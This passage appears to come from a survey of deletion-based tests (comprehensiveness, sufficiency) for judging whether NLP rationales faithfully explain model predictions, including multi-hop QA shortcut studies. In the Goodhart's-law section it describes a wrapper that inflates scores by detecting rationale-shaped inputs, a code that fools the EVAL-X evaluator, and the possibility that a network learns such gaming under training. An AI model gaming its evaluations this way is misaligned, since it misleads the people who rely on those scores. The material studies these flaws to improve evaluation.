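The table compares this claim with the concert hall question, which a reader needs both Maren sentences to answer. The probabilities are invented, and the concert hall text leaves out the sentence about Renn.

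| Rationale | Full text | Without the rationale | Rationale only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Crawford sentence | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both Crawford sentences | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| One Maren sentence | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Both Maren sentences | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

Suppose the model based its verdict on Crawford entirely on the first sentence. A rationale containing only that sentence is correct, but its comprehensiveness is 0.02 because the model uses the second sentence when the first is deleted. Deletion tests which sentences the model needs to reach its answer, and these can differ from the ones it used. Adding the second sentence to the rationale raises the score to 0.45, even though the model didn't use it for the original verdict.

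The concert hall question has the opposite problem. A rationale with only one of the two Maren sentences gets nearly the same comprehensiveness score as the complete rationale, because removing either sentence breaks the chain. Only the sufficiency score shows that a sentence is missing. So for multi-hop questions, a high comprehensiveness score doesn't mean that the rationale contains the whole chain.

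The two scores can also rank rationales in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small artificial model whose input has four parts. With the model's output scaled to probabilities, a rationale made of parts 2 and 3 has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.65, while a rationale made of parts 3 and 4 has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a sufficiency of 0.70. Since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency scores are better, the second rationale ranks higher on comprehensiveness but lower on sufficiency.

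The difficulty with Crawford is an old problem in the philosophy of causation called overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough to produce an event. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces most causal tests of neural networks to David Lewis's counterfactual theory, on which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. An overdetermined event depends on neither of its causes, so a test that removes one at a time misses both. Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

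A developer can detect redundancy by also deleting sentences in pairs. If removing both Crawford sentences changes the model's output but removing either one alone does not, each can substitute for the other. A FEVER article of twelve sentences has only 66 pairs, so the check takes little compute, though it would not catch a fact stated three times. It also can't show which of the two sentences the model relied on when both were present.

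Redundant evidence can distort datasets as well as scores. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a benchmark whose builders masked each element of a page in turn, selected the one whose removal made the answer hardest to predict, and discarded ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions about single pages, this filter kept 68% of those whose evidence appeared only once and 37% of those whose evidence had a second copy. Only 30 questions had a second copy, so the figures are rough, but a benchmark built this way will tend to underrepresent redundant evidence.

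### How human rationales score

If gold rationales are good explanations, one might expect them to do well on deletion tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this on six datasets, four of them from ERASER, with models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. They reversed the sign of sufficiency so that high is good for both scores, and counted any rise in probability as zero:

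$$\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j\big),$$

$$\text{Comp}(r) = \max\big(0,\; m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\big).$$

The opening example, with an ERASER sufficiency of 0.10, would have a Suff of 0.90.

The human rationales did not reliably score well. With RoBERTa, average comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. Average sufficiency was 0.85 on MultiRC and 0.77 on e-SNLI, which correspond to falls in probability of about 0.15 and 0.23. Individual examples show several reasons for low scores, and not all of them are the annotators' fault.

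| Example | What people marked | Suff | Comp | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 | Evidence without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | The rationale leaves out a necessary link |
| A comment with two personal attacks | One of the attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 | The other attack is enough |
| A man sits on a couch, and the claim is that he is lying down | Enough to settle the claim | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model hasn't learned that sitting rules out lying down |
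| A harmless comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model assumes a comment is harmless even when given no text |

The album example resembles the Beecham question, where annotators included a sentence only because it gave the name of "the show". The comment with two attacks shows the same problem as the Crawford example.

The probability a model gives its original prediction can fall without the model getting more answers wrong. When RoBERTa read only the human rationales, this probability fell on both e-SNLI and MultiRC, but accuracy dropped clearly on e-SNLI and rose on MultiRC. Some researchers measure accuracy directly. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) studies models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital records, and defines both deletion scores as falls in performance instead of probability. Performance is closer to what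 a hospital cares about, but calculating it requires the correct answers, so the scores no longer measure how well a rationale explains the model's mistakes.

### Correcting for the model's starting point

The harmless comment shows that a score can reflect the model's default answer instead of the rationale. Human rationales also looked more sufficient in weak models. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower in RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than in older classifiers (logistic regression or a random forest). If a model gives nearly the same probability whatever text it receives, every rationale will seem sufficient.

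Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is the fall in probability when the model receives an empty input:

$$\text{Null} = \max\big(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j\big).$$

They then rescale both scores:

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}(r)}{\text{Comp}(x)}.$$

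$\text{Suff}(\varnothing)$ is the sufficiency of an empty rationale, and $\text{Comp}(x)$ is the comprehensiveness of a rationale containing the entire text. Both denominators equal the null difference. NormComp is therefore the share of the null difference that deleting the rationale removes, and NormSuff is the share that the rationale alone preserves. Carton and colleagues limit both scores to between 0 and 1.

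Compare the model from the opening example with a second, invented model that leans heavily towards "supported".

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rationale only | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Without the rationale | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Empty input | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| ERASER sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ERASER comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.09 |
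| NormSuff (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| NormComp (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The second model's rationale has a slightly better ERASER sufficiency score. But that model gives "supported" a probability of 0.80 with no text, and the rationale raises it by only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the full text. The high starting probability also makes the rationale's comprehensiveness look very poor. Removing the rationale eliminates nearly all of the 0.10 increase, but a drop that small still gives a low score.

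Normalisation explained some of Carton and colleagues' puzzling results. On FEVER, deleting the human rationale had affected RoBERTa more when it predicted "refuted" than when it predicted "supported". The difference disappeared after normalisation, which suggests that the model predicted "supported" by default. On MultiRC, a similar difference between true and false answers remained, so the model's default can't explain it. Normalisation also removed the weaker models' apparent advantage in sufficiency.

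The correction can turn small changes into large scores when the null difference it divides by is small. On a set of film review snippets, logistic regression often assigned its predictions a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, and the human rationales received very high normalised scores as a result. The scores can also shift during training after accuracy has settled, so the same rationale may score differently on two equally accurate versions of a model. Namazov and colleagues used these normalised scores in the legal study.

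Carton and colleagues also moved random tokens, a few at a time, from each human rationale into the rest of the text and measured how quickly the normalised scores fell. If the tokens in a rationale depend on one another, sufficiency should fall quickly, because the remaining tokens no longer support the answer. Comprehensiveness should fall slowly, because the moved tokens are of little use by themselves. If the tokens are redundant, the reverse should happen. MultiRC mostly showed the first pattern, as expected for questions that need several sentences, and film reviews showed the second.

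### Comparing one model with another

An empty input accounts for a model's default answer, but not for how widely the model spreads its reliance over the text. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that add up four weighted features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Both models output 1 when all the features are present and 0 when none are, and each model's weights explain it perfectly.

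Suppose we delete the features in order of importance and average the resulting drops in the model's output. The first model's output drops by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer features.

Redundancy has a similar effect. In two other models, the features come in two pairs, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. If either feature in a pair is enough, as with the Crawford sentences, the highest possible comprehensiveness is 0.6. If both are necessary, as with the Maren sentences, it is 0.925, because the first deletion already removes 0.7.

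Edin and colleagues therefore search for the best and worst deletion orders for each model and text, and rescale the score to the range between the scores of those two orders. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Even an approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

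Rescaling changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On a set of news articles, the correlation between the old and new comprehensiveness rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods (1 would mean no change). It is therefore reasonable to prefer LIME to attention on ERASER's MultiRC model based on the raw scores. But LIME's almost identical comprehensiveness scores on the MultiRC and FEVER models, 0.213 and 0.212, don't show that it explains both models about equally faithfully.

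## Can a deletion score improve without a better explanation?

Edin and colleagues' correction deals with differences between models, but even on a single model, a deletion score can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. The model's probability may fall because the deletion removed the evidence or because the shortened text is unlike anything in the training data, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

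### Text unlike the training data

Suppose someone deletes "architect" and "Bergen" from the two Maren sentences. The model then receives "Ida Maren was the of the Velden Concert Hall. Maren grew up in." If its answer changes, the model may have relied on the deleted words, or the ungrammatical text may have made its output erratic.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that scores computed on such text are misleading. On ordinary text, a model's output mostly reflects what it learned in training. On text outside its training distribution, the output also depends on chance factors such as the model's random starting weights. For example, two copies of a model might both give an answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text. Without the rationale, one gives 0.35 and the other 0.70,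 so comprehensiveness is 0.55 for the first and 0.20 for the second. A reader would conclude that the first copy relies more on the rationale, but the copies may differ only in how they react to text with sentences missing.

Their remedy is to train the model on both the original texts and randomly masked copies, so that shortened inputs become familiar. If comprehensiveness falls after such training, the model's reaction to unfamiliar text may have inflated the earlier score. But comprehensiveness would also fall if the model had learned to answer from whatever evidence remains, so the fall alone wouldn't show which had happened.

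ROAR, an older test for image classifiers, removes the supposedly important parts from the training data and trains a new model on the rest. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) argues that the result no longer describes the model people use. Hase and colleagues' remedy avoids this objection as long as developers deploy the model they trained on masked text. Retraining can also create new clues. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), later work showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the correct class.

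Shortened text can be more unusual for one model than for another. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) altered the tokens that three explanation methods ranked as most important in short film review excerpts. They counted an altered text as out of distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the originals. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. The ranges cover the three explanation methods.

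| Change to the important tokens | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with a mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Rewritten by one of two small language models | 0.4–1.3% | 1.3–2.6% |

The models in ERASER were fine-tuned for their tasks, so the problem may affect their scores less than those of a general-purpose language model. This is a guess, because ERASER's texts are mostly much longer than these excerpts.

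The last row is the fix that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose. A second language model rewrites the important tokens to push the prediction towards a different label, starting with 10% of the tokens and going up to 50%. The fewer tokens it has to rewrite, the better the explanation. For the fine-tuned model, the average share rewritten was 33.5% when a simple gradient method chose the tokens and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, did about as well as random choice, at 44.1%. Rewriting tests how the model responds to changed evidence instead of missing evidence, much as changing "Bergen" to "Trondheim" does.

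### Comparing with random deletions

A natural control is to compare each rationale with random selections of the same size. If shortened text is strange in general, the scores for random selections should be affected too, and any remaining difference should come from the choice of tokens.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare the rationale with 50 random selections per text and report the win rate, which is the share of those selections that the rationale beats. They keep a fifth of the tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with words from other examples. In one of their illustrations, the rationale for the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" is "gorgeous" and "seductive".

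| | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" (0.78 on the full text) | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Random selections beaten | 92% | 68% |

In the researchers' experiments, switching between deleting and replacing words moved five of 28 combinations of model and dataset across their threshold for positive evidence, a win rate of 55% against random selections. For a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, rationales based on attention beat 86.4% of random selections when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 42.6% when they replaced them. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the same task, the win rate was almost the same with deletion (77.3%) as with replacement (77.5%).

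A random baseline therefore helps only partly, because it controls for how much text is missing, but the damage may also depend on which words are missing. Replacing words instead of deleting them can introduce new words that carry information about the answer. Basu and Chakraborty filtered out words strongly linked to a label, but concede that this only reduces the risk.

### Whole sentences

Deleting sentences probably does less damage to a text than deleting words. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) identifies the truncated sentences left by token removal as a likely source of out-of-distribution text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) also describes the remaining text as often ungrammatical, and reports that masking words instead of removing them made little difference to sufficiency scores. Deleting the whole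 sentence "Maren grew up in Bergen" leaves complete sentences that could belong to an ordinary short article.

Deletion can still make a passage strange in other ways. Without the sentence that introduces Emily Beecham, the next one begins with an unexplained "she". A model trained on 300-token passages may also react oddly to a 50-token passage, even if it is grammatical. Basu and Chakraborty found signs of such a length effect. On long film reviews, the Llama 3.2 model's attention rationales had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement, the reverse of the pattern on e-SNLI. They suggest that deleting most of a long review degrades it severely. Deleting most of the review's sentences would shorten it just as much.

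Multi-hop datasets add another difficulty. HotpotQA's ten paragraphs always contain the evidence for the answer, so a model trained on them has had no training on questions whose evidence is missing. When that evidence is deleted, the model's probabilities may mean very little, even if every remaining sentence is ordinary.

The evidence doesn't show how much deleting whole sentences helps. Hase and colleagues removed only tokens, as did Basu and Chakraborty. A direct test would delete the same amount of text from each passage, once as scattered words and once as whole sentences, and apply Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's measure of surprise to both versions.

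### A wrapper that raises the scores

A developer can also exploit the fact that shortened text looks unusual. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this for both ERASER scores in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They built a wrapper, a program that intercepts each text before it reaches the model. A BERT classifier first decides whether the text is complete, a rationale on its own, or what remains after removing a rationale. For the last two, it also identifies the label that the rationale supported.

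The wrapper sends complete texts to the original model. It outputs a probability of 1 for "positive" if the input is a rationale for "positive", and 0 if the input is what remains of a text after such a rationale is removed. The developer can easily produce training data for the classifier by running the explanation method on the training texts and splitting each one into its rationale and the remainder.

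Their example is a two-sentence film review.

| | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| "I like this movie. The acting is great." | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rationale only: "like acting is great." | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Without the rationale: "I this movie. The" | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The prediction and the rationale are exactly the same, yet comprehensiveness more than doubles. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency. The figures here follow ERASER's convention.)

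No model that gives the full review a probability of 0.7 could score better. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the full-text probability:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \le 1.$$

The original model scores $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, and the wrapped one scores the maximum of 1. The combined score depends only on the two shortened texts, which no user would ever submit.

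The wrapper also works on ERASER's datasets, where the rationale is the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores. On film reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the answer score. The effect was similar on MultiRC, whose questions take several sentences to answer.

| Method on MultiRC | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped | Answer F1, original | Answer F1, wrapped |
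|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Gradients | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Randomly chosen tokens, which can't explain anything, scored 0.75 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.31 without it. The scores stop short of the maximum because the classifier sometimes misjudges the kind of text. On MultiRC, it was right for between 82% and 91% of texts, depending on the method. (A few rows in the published tables are identical for different datasets, which looks like a copying error, but the MultiRC rows are not among them.)

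An evaluator can block this trick by choosing the model and scoring only the explanations that others submit for it. The wrapper works by changing the model, so it has no effect on a comparison between LIME and attention on a model the evaluator has chosen. But the evaluator can't do this for systems that come with their own selector and predictor, because the developer supplies the model being tested.

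### Could it happen by accident?

No honest developer would install such a wrapper, but a neural network could learn the same behaviour if its training rewards good deletion scores. Kamp and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned language models with a loss that included faithfulness criteria such as sufficiency. Such a loss rewards a model for using the evidence in the rationale, but it equally rewards becoming confident whenever a text looks like a rationale. A single network could learn to do this without a separate classifier and without anyone intending it.

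Model selection could have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a model with equal accuracy and publishes the one with the highest comprehensiveness. That version may rely most on its rationales, or it may lose confidence most sharply when text is missing. Hsia and colleagues show that scores can rise substantially without better explanations, but they did not investigate whether this has happened in published systems. They also argue that benchmarks are meant to be optimised within their rules, so optimising a good one should lead to real progress.

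Training on masked text, as Hase and colleagues propose, would make shortened inputs more familiar to the model but would not prevent every kind of gaming. EVAL-X, another test that Hsia and colleagues examined, is meant to detect selectors that signal an answer through their choice of text instead of providing evidence. It uses a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked texts. If the evaluator is much less accurate on the rationales than the original model, the selector is probably signaling answers.

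Hsia and colleagues got past it with a simple code. They took the model's predicted label for a film review, then selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with the model's 92.5%, which was just within the ten-point drop they allowed. With a hundred words, the gap almost disappeared. The selected words were typical of positive or negative reviews in general, so the evaluator could predict the label from the code as it would from evidence. Zheng and colleagues' hidden classifier worked in much the same way.

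### When the scores prefer different rationales

Even when the text looks ordinary and the developer is honest, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two rationales in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if this happens for at least one pair of explanations, on one model and one input. Because one example is enough, the definition doesn't indicate how often the rankings conflict.

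Their four-part model, mentioned earlier, shows why it can happen. Its output is 1 when all the parts are present. These are the outputs behind the two scores, scaled to probabilities:

| Rationale | Output from the rationale only | Output without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
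| Parts 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Parts 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Parts 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency because the model's output is 0.35 given only those parts and 0.30 given only parts 3 and 4. Parts 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers the output to 0.05, while removing parts 2 and 3 lowers it only to 0.25. The two scores can disagree because they compare different pairs of outputs. Erratic model behavior doesn't explain the disagreement, since adding a part never lowers the output.

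A third measure, infidelity, ranks the last row first. In this example, it tests how well importance scores predict the fall in output when each part is deleted alone. Those falls are 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so an explanation with exactly these scores is perfect by this measure. Its two highest-scoring parts, 1 and 2, make the worst rationale by both ERASER scores.

Such conflicts also occur outside artificial models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports a study that used another deletion test, which measures the fraction of important tokens that must be removed before the model's decision changes. The explanations that did best on that test could do worst on sufficiency.

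### Choosing a test by its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues don't consider any one of these measures correct in general. The intended use of a rationale determines what it is meant to show, and therefore which measure fits.

They apply this to US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. Each factor's share is its average effect on the score over every order in which the factors could be changed.

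Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

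The unlisted factors work like the two Maren sentences, which support the answer only together. Shanklin and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which either of two factors triggers the full penalty. Correcting just one then changes nothing, as with the two Crawford sentences, so neither factor gets any credit in a test that changes one at a time. They conclude that the purpose of the notice rules out some choices but doesn't settle how to treat factors that interact. This leaves a gap for multi-hop questions, where sentences normally interact.

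Still, the purpose of a sentence-level rationale helps narrow the choice of test. A developer who wants to know which edits to a document could change an answer should delete sentences and observe the output, which is closer to comprehensiveness. Someone who wants to show users a few sentences instead of a long article needs those sentences to be enough to support the answer, which is closer to sufficiency, although the model's confidence is only a proxy for whether they are enough for a human reader. Even the right test gives unreliable numbers if the model reacts erratically to shortened text.

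Kamp and colleagues tested whether a good sufficiency score predicts that training a model on the rationales will improve it. They trained four small language models on six datasets with human rationales or word labels that could serve as rationales, pushing each model's attention towards the rationale. One would expect this to help most where the rationale alone is enough for the model to answer.

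The results did not support this. With BERT, datasets with better average sufficiency tended to show larger gains, but the correlation was far from significant (−0.49 with six data points, p = 0.33). Among individual texts, the trained BERT model was more accurate on those with worse sufficiency scores. On the task where training on rationales had helped BERT most, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the worst scores than on the tenth with the best. On the task where this training had helped least, the difference was 15 points. GPT-Neo showed a similar pattern (75 and 38 points), Pythia a weak one (9 and 4), and ModernBERT almost none (1 and −7).

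Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how much the surrounding text affects the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact" instead of sufficiency. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, though. In their illustration, the score is the fall in the probability of the correct label. If a model with two labels misclassifies a text, that probability starts below 0.5, so any fall of more than 0.5 must come from a text the model classified correctly. Still, the study shows that a low sufficiency score is a poor guide to which rationales are worth training on.

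### What to report with a deletion score

Each of these problems is easier to notice if the report includes more than the final number. For a sentence-level rationale, a careful report would give:

- The claim that the score is meant to test, and why that claim matters to the people who will use the rationale.
- The unit and amount of text removed, and the results for at least one other way of removing it, such as putting unrelated sentences in its place.
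- Results for random selections of the same size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also matches the number of altered tokens across explanation methods, so that a method that highlights long phrases has no advantage over one that highlights single words.
- The model's average probability for its answer on the full text, the rationale alone, the remainder and an empty input. Readers can then calculate both scores and correct for the model's default answer. They may also notice something like Hsia and colleagues' wrapper, which on film reviews gave the rationales an average probability of 100% and the remainders 1.6%.
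- Whether the developers trained the model on shortened text, and whether they used deletion scores to train or choose it.

An explanation can get an excellent score and still do worse than most random selections. Basu and Chakraborty tested 120 combinations of model, task and score, using the written reasoning steps of ten large language models. They counted a raw ERASER-style score as good if it was above 0.5, and a win rate as good if it was above 55%. For comprehensiveness, the two measures disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those only the raw score was good. Basu and Chakraborty chose these thresholds themselves, and DeYoung and colleagues did publish random baselines with ERASER's first results. Even so, the gap can be large. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answering common sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95, close to perfect, but the explanation beat only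 19% of random selections.

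## Do correct answers depend on every annotated sentence?

A deletion test can also remove gold sentences instead of the ones a system selected. Suppose a system answers the Beecham question correctly and returns all four gold sentences. If it would have given the same answer without the two sentences about Beecham, it did not need to know which series she is known for. Neither the correct answer nor the perfect overlap with the gold rationale then shows that it combined the two documents.

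### One paragraph is often enough

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tests a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. The model reads the ten paragraphs given with each HotpotQA question separately, proposes an answer from each, and scores how likely each paragraph is to contain no answer. It returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. Its answer F1 was 67.1, while the best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 69.8.

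One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, then that the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects. The model didn't always need the full question either. When the researchers kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word, its F1 fell to 52.1.

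People can take the same shortcuts. Graduate students in natural language processing who were given all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.4 on 200 bridge questions. A second group scored 82.1 without the gold paragraph that leads to the answer. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand.

| What a reader needs | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both gold paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors offer no other answer of the right kind | 35% |
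| One paragraph, because part of the question already identifies the answer | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% |
| Unclear (wrong or ambiguous annotation) | 4% |

The question about the actress who played Corliss Archer is in the second row. It can be answered without identifying the film, because only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position. Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. On the 45% that clearly require both paragraphs, the single-paragraph model scored 54.5, which is close to chance because most of these questions have two possible answers.

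Replacing the distractors may not fix the problem in the second row, because harder distractors can lower a score without making the second paragraph necessary. The researchers picked new distractors that their model mistook for the source of the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on distractors of this kind, its F1 recovered to 60.1, although the model still read one paragraph at a time.

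In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scores each sentence against the question without any information from the other sentences. The model only has to pick a sentence that contains the answer.

| Dataset | Random sentence | Best single-sentence model |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 57.2% |
| WikiHop (multi-hop questions about Wikipedia) | 6.5% | 66.1% |
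| SQuAD (mostly single-hop questions) | 22.1% | 88.0% |

One HotpotQA question asks in which city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended reasoning goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi. However, the sentence containing the answer describes "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats much of the question. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that the test is somewhat lenient, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers that only other sentences could distinguish between.

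WikiHop, whose questions come with a list of candidate answers, had a worse problem. A model that saw only the question and the list chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%.

### Finding each half separately

These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but not that ordinary systems, which read all the paragraphs together, use them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) introduced a test for disconnected reasoning (DiRe), in which a system finds each piece of evidence without using the other. The test works on any system.

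Let $C$ be the supplied paragraphs, of which $f_1$ and $f_2$ are gold. The system answers the question twice, from $C \setminus \{f_1\}$ and from $C \setminus \{f_2\}$, and the test keeps whichever answer the system was more confident in. If that answer is correct, the system could have reached it without connecting the two gold paragraphs. For rationales, the test pools the evidence the system selected in the two runs and compares it with the gold evidence. With $n$ gold paragraphs there are $2^{n-1}-1$ ways to divide them into two groups, and success on any one counts.

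To estimate how much of a system's score needs connected reasoning, the researchers take the lower of its normal score and its score on this test for each question. They average these lower scores to get the disconnected part, then subtract it from the system's average normal score to get the connected part. XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, of which 17.5 points remained after the subtraction. HotpotQA's much simpler baseline had roughly the same remainder, so almost all of XLNet's advantage over it came from answers that didn't require both paragraphs at once.

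Removing a paragraph could have distorted the scores by making the inputs unfamiliar to the systems, as in other deletion tests. The team therefore trained the systems briefly on 1% or 5% of the altered inputs, which hardly changed the results. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect information across paragraphs. As expected, it scored nearly the same on the test as on ordinary HotpotQA.

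A model can also score high on overlap with gold rationales without connecting the hops. The team trained XLNet on the altered inputs, none of which contained both gold paragraphs, and its pooled selections matched the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the gold sentences with an F1 of 75.7. The sentence score is slightly above the 72.5 of the larger HUG, which was trained without gold rationales.

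Trivedi and colleagues proposed adding copies of each HotpotQA question with a gold paragraph missing, and giving a system credit only if it also labels those copies unanswerable. This makes it harder to score well through disconnected reasoning, which means answering without combining information from the supporting facts. The answer F1 that XLNet could reach this way fell from 59.8 to 40.7, which is an improvement, but the model could still get many answers right without connecting the facts.

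### Word matching in MultiRC

MultiRC's gold rationales always contain at least two sentences, yet Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence models answered about as well as a BERT model that read the whole passage. The full-text model could have reached a similar score by combining sentences, so the researchers checked whether it answered the same items correctly. They grouped the test items by how many of three single-sentence models, trained without gold rationales, had answered them correctly.

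| Single-sentence models that were correct | Items | Full-text BERT, answer F1 | Word-overlap classifier, answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 93.3 | 69.7 |
| Two | 1,114 | 65.7 | 45.2 |
| One | 779 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| None | 641 | 11.8 | 28.8 |

A model that combined sentences should have its advantage in the bottom row, where one sentence wasn't enough. Instead, full-text BERT did far worse there than a coin toss would. It probably relied on many of the same cues, and those cues pointed the wrong way. (All the models were versions of BERT with the same training data, so they may share other weaknesses too.)

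The classifier in the last column scores each sentence by counting the words it shares with the answer option and adding 0.4 times the number it shares with the question. It then predicts "true" or "false" using only the two counts for the highest-scoring sentence. It scored 58.1 on the whole test set, well below BERT, but 69.7 on the easiest group, which contains nearly half of all items.

Glockner and colleagues also removed every gold sentence from the passages and reran a full-text BERT model. It still rejected 81.8% of the false options, which need no supporting evidence, but accepted only 28.4% of the true ones.

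### Removing one hop at a time

All of these models are old and small. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran a deletion test on three recent ones: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model first answers from the full text. It then answers again several times, each time with the gold evidence for one hop missing. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) is the share of these deletions that make a correct answer wrong:

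$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}^+|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih}).$$

Here $\mathcal{I}^+$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly from the full text, and $H_i$ is the set of deletions for question $i$. $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the answer is still correct after deletion $h$ and 0 if not.

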